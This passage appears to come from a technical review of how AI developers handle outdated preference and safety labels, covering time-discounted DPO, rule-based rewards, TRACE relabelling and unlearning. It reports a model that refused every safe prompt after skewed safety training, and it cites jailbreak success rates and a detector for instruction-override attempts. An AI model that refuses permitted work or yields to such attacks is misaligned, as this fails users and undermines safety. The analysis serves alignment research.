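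The bound also depends on two kinds of coverage. The reference model's responses must vary in every direction that the features can describe, which Son and colleagues write as $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) > 0$. $\Sigma_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and its smallest eigenvalue is zero if some direction never varies. If no response in the data declines politely, for instance, the labels can't show how much people value polite refusals. The labels must also cover the whole period, with between $\underline{m}$ and $\bar{m}$ of them in every time step and $\underline{m}$ above zero. Many developers buy labels in a few large batches, so they would have to choose steps long enough for each to contain labels.

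With fixed preferences, standard methods achieve a regret bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving that bound takes four times as many labels, while halving Son and colleagues' $n^{-1/4}$ bound takes 16 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual errors may fall faster. Son and colleagues conclude that their rate matches other methods for fixed preferences, but it matches an earlier result for labels with a known rate of random errors and is slower than the standard rate.

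The arithmetic also depends on the drift budget $B_T$ staying the same as the dataset grows. Since each step holds a limited number of labels, more labels mean a longer history. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets larger with more data. The bound shrinks only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than the square root of $n$.

The formula for $\gamma$ is also hard to use in practice, because it requires knowing $B_T$, the total distance the weights move. In the artificial experiment, $B_T$ can be calculated because the researchers specified the drift themselves. It is about 3.14, so with $d = 8$ and $T = 101$ the formula recommends a discount of 0.94, well within the range that worked. Nobody has a comparable figure for how far chatbot users' preferences moved between 2023 and 2026.

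### The experiments

Son and colleagues ran four sets of experiments, each with 100 time steps of training data and a test at step 101. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implied scores favoured the response preferred at step 101. All but the artificial experiment used Llama-2-7B.

| Data | Simulated change | Training labels | Result of discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
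| Artificial choices among 16 responses | Preferences shift gradually between steps 33 and 66 | 2,000 | Above 80% accuracy, well ahead of ordinary DPO |
| Survey questions on global issues | American answers give way to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | 10,000 | Above 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts | One reward model replaces another at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | Up to about 20 points better than ordinary DPO |
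| Prompts from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | A score for safety replaces a score for helpfulness | 15,000 | Up to about 20 points better after a sudden change, over 10 after a gradual one |

The gaps were largest when preferences changed late. After a switch at step 81, only a fifth of the labels reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. A discount of 0.95 gives that fifth about 65% of the total weight.

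All of this drift was simulated. Changing an American's answers into a Japanese person's answers is a reasonable test of the mathematics, but it doesn't show how fast opinion changes in either country. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues used real answers, but they covered only about two weeks.

The simulated changes were also very large. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the researchers chose pairs so that the old and new reward models disagreed on 50% to 100% of them. In the mildest case, with 50% disagreement and a change halfway through, a quarter of all training labels were outdated, compared with the earlier rough estimate of under 4% for outdated facts. Son and colleagues report that ordinary DPO did just as well as discounting when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. At 70%, between 35% and 56% of the training labels were outdated, depending on when the change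 came. Discounting did help at 70% on the helpful-harmless prompts, provided the change was recent. A developer with a few per cent of outdated labels should still not expect anything like a 20-point gain in overall accuracy.

In the helpful-harmless experiments with a sudden change, the discount came from a formula that uses the date of the change, $t_{\text{cp}}$:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\ln 100}{100 - t_{\text{cp}}}$$

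For a change at step 81, the formula gives 0.76, and a label from the step just before the change has a weight of 0.4%. This in effect deletes the outdated labels. The formula requires the date of the change, and a developer who knew that date could delete the labels directly. The survey and UltraFeedback experiments are fairer tests because they used 0.95 regardless of when the change happened.

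Discounting also favours newer labels whether or not they make the model safer. In the helpful-harmless data, the old labels reward helpfulness and the new ones reward safety, so discounting the old ones makes the model safer. If the order were reversed, the same loss would train the safe behaviour out of the model. The method also can't distinguish a new norm from a new group of raters. With a discount of 0.95, the latest 14 of 100 steps carry half of the total weight, so one unusual batch of recent labels can do a lot of damage.

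### Old labels that are still right

To address the worry that discounting older labels loses information, Son and colleagues ran an experiment without drift. They used a single reward model to label all 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so every old label was still correct, and trained with and without the discount. The two training curves matched. They therefore recommend the method even to developers who don't know whether their data has drifted, since it seems to do no harm when it isn't needed.

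This result is useful, but it probably reflects that dataset more than discounting in general. An effective sample of 3,850 pairs may have been enough for Llama-2-7B to learn what it could from this data. With 500 test pairs, measured accuracy also has a margin of error of about four points, so the test could miss a small drop.

A bigger problem with the design is that the researchers assigned pairs to time steps at random, so old and new labels covered the same topics. The regret bound relies on a similar assumption, that the kinds of prompts don't change with time. In a real dataset, some topics may appear only in old labels. For example, a developer may have collected 50 labels about a dangerous mixture of household chemicals after an incident, then moved on to other topics because the model had learned to handle that one.

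Suppose those 50 labels are 60 steps old. With a discount of 0.95 per step, they count as 2.3 new labels. This wouldn't matter if they were the only data, because unanimous labels favor the same answer at any weight. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If 200 new pairs reward direct, practical answers to cleaning questions, the older labels go from one for every 4 new ones to about one for every 87. The model may then give direct, practical answers about the dangerous mixture too, especially if training stops after a fixed number of steps. This would hardly change an average over 500 ordinary test prompts.

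Age is therefore a poor proxy for whether a label is outdated when most old labels are still correct, and for some safety labels it carries almost no information. A rule against explaining how to make nerve gas is unlikely to change, while advice about which scams are common may be outdated within a year. Applying the same age discount to every label ignores this difference. *LifeAlign* (2025), a method for training on a series of preference tasks, addresses the opposite concern by protecting behaviour the model learned earlier while fitting new preferences.

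A power law would reduce the problem because it discounts very old labels less. *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) uses one for models that recommend products, with relevance falling in inverse proportion to the square root of elapsed time. The paper uses this formula to set how large the gap between two items' scores should be, but the same curve could be used to weight labels. At 30 steps, a label would keep 18% of its full weight, close to the 21% left by a discount of 0.95 per step. At 100 steps, it would keep 10%, compared with 0.6% under the discount. Very old labels would keep some influence, but more outdated labels would also continue to affect training.

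### Letting errors or topics set the discount

Several newer works look for something better than age. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, use prediction errors. Their system is a small network that chooses which of several language models' responses to show to a user, and then learns from the user's rating. The language models themselves stay the same. For each user, the network keeps a running average $\varepsilon$ of its errors:

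$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + 0.7\,\lvert r - \hat{r} \rvert$$

The rating $r$ and the predicted rating $\hat{r}$ both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the network's average error for a user is 0.10, and it predicts 0.8 for a short answer that the user rates 0.2. The error of 0.6 is far above average, so $\varepsilon$ jumps to 0.45. The network then tries less familiar kinds of response with this user and becomes less confident about responses like the short answer. Its confidence about unrelated qualities, such as factual accuracy, does not change.

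Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that forgetting everything at the same rate is wasteful when only some tastes change. If preferences have changed in $s$ of the $d$ directions the network uses to describe responses, uniform forgetting must lose about $d/s$ times as much confidence as selective forgetting to achieve the same effect. With their figures of 128 directions, about five of which change, the ratio is roughly 25.

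They tested this on the PRISM ratings, inverting every rating from half of the users partway through. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average rating after the change |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Same system without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
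| Random choice | 0.542 |

Uniform discounting did 2.5 to 6 points worse than selective forgetting, depending on the rate. Without drift, selective forgetting scored 0.681, while always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating scored 0.684.

The experiment doesn't quite match the argument, though. The argument concerns people who change one taste and keep the others, such as someone who now wants longer answers but still wants accurate ones. The experiment inverts all of some people's ratings and leaves other people's unchanged. The drift is also simulated again. Every version of the network retrains on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, and the forgetting applies to the system's confidence, which affects the response it tries next. A developer who trains on a stored dataset has no next response to try.

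The theoretical case for error signals is strong when feedback keeps coming in. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences switch at unknown times, a system that never uses feedback on its actions makes mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds, while one that updates after its first error following each switch makes mistakes only in proportion to the number of switches. With a single switch at a random point in 1,000 rounds, even the best schedule fixed in advance would be wrong about 250 times on average, while the updating system could be wrong only once. The proof assumes clear-cut feedback, but when raters contradict themselves as often as those in PRISM or the kidney study, a single error is weak evidence of a change.

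Research on search suggests that the right discount depends on the topic. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) blends two versions of a document search model, one aligned with 2018 and the other with 2021, and finds the best mixture for each of several test sets. A set of questions about COVID-19 worked best with a heavy weight on 2021, and a set of claims about climate change with a weight of 0.7. Two sets of scientific material did well with lower weights. Some of this pattern reflects when people compiled each test set, and finding documents is a different task from judging responses. *AIF-Gen*, by Mohammadzadeh, Chmura and colleagues, is more relevant to preference labels. The researchers generated 18 artificial datasets in which the prompts, the preferences or both change, gradually or in jumps. Ordinary DPO on a very small model had trouble generalising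 across changing preferences, and they concluded that developers have to match the training method to the type of change.

None of these works trains a language model on real, dated preference labels with a separate discount for each topic, but a developer could try it without new mathematics. The weight of a label on topic $c$ would be $\gamma_c^{\,T-t-1}$. To choose each $\gamma_c$, the developer would hold back the newest labels on that topic, train on the rest with several discounts, and keep the discount whose model best predicts those newest labels. The developer wouldn't need to know the drift budget, but would need many labels. With 500 held-back labels, differences of two or three percentage points in accuracy between discounts could easily be due to chance.

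The procedure fails for topics with very few new labels, such as the dangerous household mixture. For these, the developer can set $\gamma_c = 1$, which keeps the old labels at full weight until someone checks them.

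## Relabelling old data under a new rule

After a rule change, a developer can have people or an AI judge check every old label against the text of the new rule, rather than relying only on the label's age. The developer can also stop relying on stored safety labels and have an AI model score each new response against the rule during training.

### Asking people again

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they have errors too. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous guidelines, raters whose interpretation drifts, and labels that become less consistent as a project grows.

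*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes similar trouble at OpenAI. When a user mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A less obvious problem was that the data had too few examples of refusals as bad responses. Raters scored four responses to each prompt. The instructions asked for a varied set but didn't say how often the set for a safe prompt should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of these sets did, so refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The model trained on this data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, although safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues fixed this by replacing one of the weaker responses to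 each safe prompt with a refusal.

Each of those labels could have been correct by itself. A rule change that flips many pairs in one direction can upset the balance in the same way, no matter who relabels them. Before training, a developer should count how often refusals and other common kinds of response appear as chosen and as rejected.

An AI judge can apply one written rule to the whole dataset in a few days, but it has to interpret the wording. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) describes a way to make the wording clearer. The researchers had a model reconstruct the reasoning behind human labels, then used that reasoning to rewrite the rating guidelines. Different AI models agreed with one another more often after the rewrite. To use this method after a rule change, a developer would first need some human labels made under the new rule, because the reasoning behind the old labels follows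 the old one.

### Scoring by explicit rules

OpenAI developed rule-based rewards partly to avoid relabelling old data. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that when the company's safety rules change, the feedback it has already collected may no longer apply, and it then needs new data. OpenAI had used the method since GPT-4 launched in 2023, before it introduced safe completions with GPT-5.

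The method splits a written policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Rules then specify which combinations are desirable for each kind of prompt. The ideal reply to a request for malware, for instance, apologises briefly, declines, and doesn't lecture the user. A language model called the grader reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is:

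$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained only on judgements of helpfulness in the main experiments. Most of the features $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities, and the rest combine those probabilities into broader categories such as "ideal". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of prompt. The weights $w_i$ determine how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward.

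To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. For every two responses in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

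This loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model scores a plain refusal 1.5 and a refusal with a lecture 2.0. With no rules, the loss is 1.5. Suppose also that the grader puts the probability of "criticises the user's request" at 0.1 for the plain refusal and 0.9 for the lecture, and that this proposition has a weight of −2. Adding the weighted probabilities to the scores gives totals of 1.3 and 0.2, so the plain refusal leads by 1.1 points and the loss is zero.

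If a new rule bans apologies in refusals, the developer changes "contains a short apology" from desirable to undesirable, ranks the responses again and refits the weights. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. Adding a new proposition takes longer, because somebody has to write instructions for the grader and test them. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand for this purpose. After either update, the language model has to go through reinforcement learning again before its behaviour changes. OpenAI says such updates don't need extensive retraining, but this applies only to the reward.

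The researchers compared three large models, with members of their own team as the evaluators:

| Training data for safety | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, with an F1 score of 97.1 against 91.7 for human labels. But F1 weighs unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers equally, and many developers wouldn't. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model trained with rules gave unsafe answers about 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the model trained on human labels.

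Mu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Training with it produced a model that refused too much. Adding the rule-based score made the resulting model safer and reduced its unnecessary refusals by about 10 percentage points. A score based on the current rules can therefore partly override an outdated reward model, even if nobody corrects the old labels.

The method depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. Average accuracy on single propositions was 94% for the largest model but only 75% for the next size down. If a verdict depends on five propositions and the errors are independent, even the largest model judges all five correctly in only $0.936^5 \approx 72\%$ of cases. Many of these errors won't change which response ranks higher, but some will.

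Rules that depend on degree are also hard to split into yes-or-no statements. Mu and colleagues give essay quality as an example. OpenAI's 2025 ban on "meaningful facilitation" is probably another, since applying it requires judging how much a response would help a criminal.

### Inverting, suppressing or retaining a pair

A developer can reuse stored preference pairs by having an AI judge sort them under the new rule. Sen Sharma and colleagues presented their version, TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). TRACE starts with a model trained under the old rule and the pairs used to train it. For each pair, the judge decides separately whether the chosen response and the rejected response comply with the new rule.

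- If only the rejected response complies, TRACE inverts the pair.
- If neither response complies, it suppresses both.
- If the chosen response complies, it retains the pair, whatever the verdict on the other response.

Take a health chatbot whose old rule was never to discuss medicines. The new rule requires general information about medicines when a user asks for it, but forbids recommending a dose for a particular person. Here are five made-up pairs, sorted by hand:

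| Prompt | Old chosen response | Old rejected response | Which comply now? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is ibuprofen for? | "I can't discuss medicines." | "It relieves pain, fever and inflammation." | Only the rejected one | Invert |
| How much ibuprofen should I give my son? | "I can't advise on that. Please ask a pharmacist." | A specific dose | Only the chosen one | Retain |
| What does ibuprofen do, and how many should I take? | "I can't discuss medicines." | "It relieves pain. Take two." | Neither | Suppress both |
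| How can I get rid of a headache? | "Rest and drink some water." | "Rest, drink some water, or try an ordinary painkiller." | Both | Retain |
| What are antibiotics for? | "I can't discuss medicines." | "They cure colds and flu." | Only the rejected one | Invert |

The third pair shows why a developer can't just swap the labels on every pair whose chosen response now breaks the rule. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this mistake the false dichotomy. The rejected response may be wrong too, as with outdated facts. A good answer would explain what ibuprofen does and refer the user to the leaflet for the dose, but neither stored response does this.

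The sorting misses a problem in the antibiotics pair. The rejected response gives general information, as the new rule requires, but the information is false because antibiotics don't work against viruses. A judge given only the revised rule would invert the pair, and the model would learn a medical error from it. The judge therefore needs the whole written policy, including any rule about accuracy, and a way to check facts.

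### The losses and the impact weights

Each action has its own loss. In the formulas below, $y_w$ is still the old chosen response and $y_l$ the old rejected one. The scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ are defined as in DPO, with the model trained under the old rule as the reference model.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invert}} = -\log \sigma(s_l - s_w)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = -\log \sigma(-s_w) - \log \sigma(-s_l)$$

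$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The inversion loss is the DPO loss with the two responses swapped, although Sen Sharma and colleagues label it IPO, the name of a related method. The suppression loss, which comes from research on unlearning, makes both responses less probable. In the third formula, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. A retained pair therefore only keeps the model's behaviour close to the reference model's.

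TRACE also gives more weight to conflicting pairs that seem to move the model towards the new rule. The software first puts together a small "gold" batch of pairs in the order that the new rule favours and calculates $g_{\text{gold}}$, the gradient of the preference loss on this batch. It then calculates the gradient $g_i$ of each conflicting pair's own loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$ changes the gold loss by about $-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{gold}}, g_i\rangle$, where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. A large positive product means that learning from this pair also helps with the gold batch. The weight is:

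$$v_i = \frac{\max\big(0, \langle g_{\text{gold}}, g_i\rangle\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0, \langle g_{\text{gold}}, g_k\rangle\big)}$$

Real gradients have billions of entries, but two are enough for an example. If $g_{\text{gold}} = (2, 1)$ and three conflicting pairs have the gradients $(1, 1)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the dot products are 3, −1 and 1. TRACE sets the negative one to zero and divides by the sum, which gives weights of 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The complete loss is:

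$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACE}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{conflicts}} v_i\,\mathcal{L}_i + \alpha \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{retained}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain},\,j}$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the inversion or suppression loss, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the retained pairs limit changes to the model. The 2025 preprint of *The Realignment Problem* applies weights only to suppressed pairs and allows those weights to be negative, which could make training favour a forbidden response. The ICML version fixes both problems.

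The gold batch also has weaknesses. The example settings in the code published as *TRACE* (2026) give it 100 pairs, about a third of them from the suppressed group. Since those pairs have no compliant response, the software draws one at random from the compliant responses to all prompts. The "gold" answer to a question about ibuprofen could therefore be a paragraph about tax. A batch of 100 may also contain no examples of a rare topic. Conflicting pairs on that topic could then get weights close to zero, so the model would hardly learn the part of the new rule that applies to them.

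### How well TRACE worked

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their main dataset was 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection covering 19 kinds of harm. They wrote the new rule themselves, ranking the harms in four tiers, allowing exceptions for purposes such as teaching and historical analysis, and adding requirements such as acknowledging uncertainty. For a second dataset, SynthValueBench, GPT-4o wrote pairs under a simpler rule with four topics. The revised version of that rule left two topics unchanged, required blunter criticism of users' work, and banned discussion of alternative medicine. Neither rule change comes from a real company's revision.

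The researchers compared TRACE with U2A, an unlearning method, and with ordinary DPO on fully relabelled pairs. Each figure in the table is either for PKU-SafeRLHF or an average that includes it.

| Measure | DPO on relabelled pairs | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators preferred it to U2A | 87.1% | 81.8% | – |
| HellaSwag score (81.4 before the update) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Successful attacks that used a fictional story | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
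| Successful attacks that told the model not to refuse | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

For the first row, annotators saw anonymous responses from all three models and chose the one that best followed the new rule. They preferred TRACE to U2A 81.8% of the time, whereas two equally good methods would each win 50% of the time. On the project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues wrongly describe the 81.8% as the share of the gap between unlearning and full relabelling that TRACE closes.

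The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better estimate of the gap between U2A and DPO on relabelled pairs. TRACE's 81.8% win rate against U2A corresponds to a lead of 1.50 points, and DPO's 87.1% corresponds to a lead of 1.91, so TRACE closes about 79% of the gap. In the preprint's direct comparison, however, annotators preferred DPO to TRACE 68.2% of the time, a lead of 0.76 points. Adding this to TRACE's 1.50-point lead over U2A gives a total gap of 2.26 points, of which TRACE closes 66%.

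HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. TRACE lost 3.2 points on it, and 4.1 points after the SynthValueBench update. U2A lost less in both cases. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. Attacks using a fictional story succeeded slightly more often against TRACE than against U2A, and more than twice as often as against the model trained with DPO on relabelled pairs.

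DPO on relabelled pairs did better than TRACE on every row of the table. Sen Sharma and colleagues treat it as an upper bound that would normally require expensive new annotation. But in the published code, GPT-4o produces these "gold" labels in the same step that sorts the pairs for TRACE. So the table compares two ways of using AI labels, and doesn't show how either would compare with using new human labels. The shared step also weakens the case for TRACE's more complicated losses, because a developer who has paid for an AI judge to check every pair could try ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs first.

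### Compliance with the new rule

The researchers also measured the share of responses that complied with the new rule. Their baseline for this test, "naive oracle DPO", trains on GPT-4o's labels without TRACE's sorting or weights.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, naive DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | Gemma-2-9B, naive DPO | Gemma-2-9B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35.9% | 55.9% | 37.1% | 54.4% |
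| 10,000 | 46.5% | 65.5% | 48.2% | 66.9% |
| 20,000 | 52.2% | 70.7% | 53.9% | 71.8% |

TRACE with 5,000 pairs did slightly better than the baseline with 20,000, although for Gemma the difference is only half a point. The baseline may be weak. In a separate test of how the judge's errors affect training, DPO on the "gold" labels reached 73.8% and TRACE reached 70.2%.

Even with 20,000 pairs, about 29% of the Llama model's responses still broke the new rule. The rule has many requirements, so some of these failures may be minor, such as leaving out a source. But a developer who has just banned a dangerous kind of advice couldn't rely on this training alone. Doubling the data a second time also helped less, adding about 5 points after the first doubling had added 10 or more.

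Sen Sharma and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on the Llama model. When the software skipped the sorting and suppressed both responses in every pair, compliance fell from 70.7% to 58.1%. This test doesn't measure how much better the sorting is than swapping every conflicting pair. Removing the impact weights lowered compliance to 62.8%, so they seem useful despite the odd gold batch. Removing the loss on retained pairs raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 70.2 to 64.1.

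GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and scored compliance. If it misreads a rule the same way both times, the model learns the mistake and gets a higher score for it. In the health example, GPT-4o might treat the standard dose range on a packet as a personal recommendation. The model trained on the relabelled data would then learn to withhold this information, and its compliance score would go up. The human comparison offers some protection because the annotators made their own judgements. But they only picked the best of three responses, so their choices don't show how often the chosen response broke the rule.

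With 20% of the sorting labels flipped to imitate judge errors, TRACE still reached 61.5%, more than U2A's 55.8% with no flips. But this test doesn't show how TRACE would perform with a judge that misunderstands a rule. Artificial mistakes spread at random partly cancel out during training, while such a judge makes the same mistake on every similar pair. A developer would need human labels on those pairs to find the mistake.

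### Distinctions that the old pairs don't contain

The sorting is also too coarse for some rule changes. In the headache example, both responses comply, so TRACE retains the pair. Whoever wrote the new rule would probably prefer the response that mentions a painkiller, but the training holds the model to its old behaviour of not mentioning one. Sen Sharma and colleagues say in their conference slides that such a pair carries no new preference signal. This is true if the judge can answer only "complies" or "doesn't comply". A developer could instead ask the judge which of two compliant responses fits the new rule better, and invert the pair if the answer differs from the old label.

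Relabelling cannot add examples that the dataset never contained. Suppose the new rule treats prescription medicines differently from those sold over the counter, but every stored prompt is about ibuprofen or cough syrup. Even if the judge labels every pair correctly, the model will learn nothing about prescription medicines, so the developer needs to add prompts about them and label those too.

Suppressed pairs have a similar gap, because making two bad answers less probable doesn't show the model a good one. TRACE therefore has an option in which an AI model writes a compliant response, and training favours it over the old chosen one. The preprint's experiments used AI-written corrections that no person had checked. One sample answer about computer security labels its paragraphs "R1" to "R4", the numbers of four requirements in the new rule. No response in the old dataset could have contained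 those labels, so the trained model most likely picked them up from the corrections. With this option, TRACE needs new training data but no new human labels.

### Outdated or wrong from the start?

An AI judge will also disagree with many old labels that a rule change doesn't affect. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used public datasets and some private company data to build a guardrail for text, images and audio. The named public sources date from 2019 to 2024. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel every text and image as "passed" or "failed", with an explanation, and checked samples of its proposed changes.

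| | Texts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled again | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Gemini's label differed | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| From "passed" to "failed" | 341 | 1,353 |
| From "failed" to "passed" | 9,738 | 2,104 |

For images, the researchers kept every original "failed" label as a precaution. They therefore applied only the 1,353 changes to "failed", which replaced about 8% of the image labels instead of 20%.

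Avinash and colleagues attribute these figures to noise in the original labels. Many of those labels came from keyword searches that ignored context, so a harmless sentence with an offensive word in it counted as a failure. Such labels were wrong from the start, so the figures are not evidence that a fifth of safety labels are outdated.

The direction of the changes supports their explanation. A stricter norm or a newly discovered threat would turn "passed" into "failed", but only 341 texts, or 0.7%, changed that way. Nearly 97% of the changes to text labels went from "failed" to "passed", as expected after removing a keyword search's errors. Some of these 9,738 labels could still be outdated, because norms and rules sometimes loosen. Others may have followed a different rule, since the original datasets used various definitions that the researchers had to fit into four categories. Avinash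 and colleagues didn't count these cases separately, so the share of outdated labels is unknown.

Gemini may also have been wrong. The paper cites controlled studies in which ignoring context led to the wrong label for about 5% of posts. A rate of 21% therefore suggests that the original labels were much cruder than those in the studies, that Gemini was too lenient, or both. The paper describes repeated checks of samples but gives no error rate for Gemini's labels.

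Testing Protect on the same data doesn't resolve the question, because the test set was part of the 48,218 texts and its labels had also gone through Gemini. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had been the teacher, but Protect had learned from Gemini's labels. Protect identified attempts to override a model's instructions with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Part of that lead may come from matching Gemini's labels rather than from detecting these attempts better.

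A developer can separate outdated labels from wrong ones by having the judge label each item twice, once with the text of the old rule and once with the text of the new one.

| Judge's verdict under the old rule | Judge's verdict under the new rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the stored label | Differs from it | The label is outdated |
| Differs from it | Differs from it | The label was wrong from the start, or the judge is mistaken |
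| Differs from it | Matches it | The label was wrong, but the new rule happens to make it right |

Suppose the judge disagrees with 21 of 100 stored labels under the new rule, and with 18 of those 21 under the old rule too. Then only three labels are likely to be outdated. The other 18 would have needed checking even if the rule had never changed. The test won't work if the developer no longer has the text of the old rule, because the judge needs to see it.

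Reviewing the 18 labels is a good use of limited human time, because in each case either the label or the judge is wrong, and the judge can't determine which. A person can read a random sample of them to estimate how often the judge is wrong before the developer lets it change any labels. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for training with a reward model, collecting more human feedback only on the prompts and answers where the reward model and the language model conflict most. In experiments on two tasks, this improved the trained model even when the original reward model was biased.

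## Unlearning outdated feedback

A developer who relabels old data still has to train a model on the result. Unlearning instead takes a model that has already learned from the old labels and trains it further to remove their influence. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual standard of success, which is that the model then behaves like one trained on the retain set alone.

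By this standard, a model can lose the old answer without learning the new one. If a prompt has 300 old labels favoring response A and 100 recent ones favoring B, a model retrained without the old labels would learn B. Without recent labels, it would have to rely on similar prompts and its pretraining text, and could still answer "30" when asked how many members NATO has.

Removal alone is enough when nothing has to replace the old verdict, as with pairs judged under the style rules that OpenAI has since dropped. It may also be enough if the old labels suppressed something the model can already do. A health chatbot trained to refuse all questions about medicines probably still has information about ibuprofen from pretraining, and may provide it once the effect of the refusal training is removed. When a fact has changed, somebody usually has to teach the model the new answer.

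Zhang and colleagues note that retraining is the best method in principle but often costs too much. That is certainly true when the data to be removed comes from pretraining. Preference training comes later and uses far less data, so a developer who kept a copy of the model from before that stage can delete the outdated labels and repeat the stage. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, makes the related formal point that the original model already lacks whatever fine-tuning added. Unlearning is more attractive if the developer has lost that copy or would also have to repeat several later stages of training.

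### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes the recorded responses more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this by minimising their average log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{forget set}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$N_f$ is the number of examples in the forget set. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further. In a simple classifier, the size of each update is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model still gives the unwanted answer. This factor rises from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.999 at $p = 0.001$, so the updates are about ten times as strong when the model has almost stopped giving the answer. In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks as the model learns.

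Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model's performance on other tasks quickly drops to zero, and it starts to produce gibberish. A developer can stop early, but the right moment varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the damage caused by removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. Some versions add a retention term, which penalises changes in the model's behaviour on other text.

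| Method | Harry Potter knowledge (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 24.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retention term | 38.3 | 60.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 25.2 | 54.8% |
| Negative preference optimisation with retention term | 33.6 | 59.5% |
| CALIBURN | 2.3 | 52.2% |
| CALIBURN with retention term | 0.0 | 59.5% |

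Gradient ascent removed what the model had learned from the books, along with nearly everything else the test could measure. Adding the retention term preserved the model's general knowledge, but also almost everything it had learned from the books.

### A weight that shrinks

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is DPO without the chosen response. It treats each example in the forget set as a rejected response and minimises:

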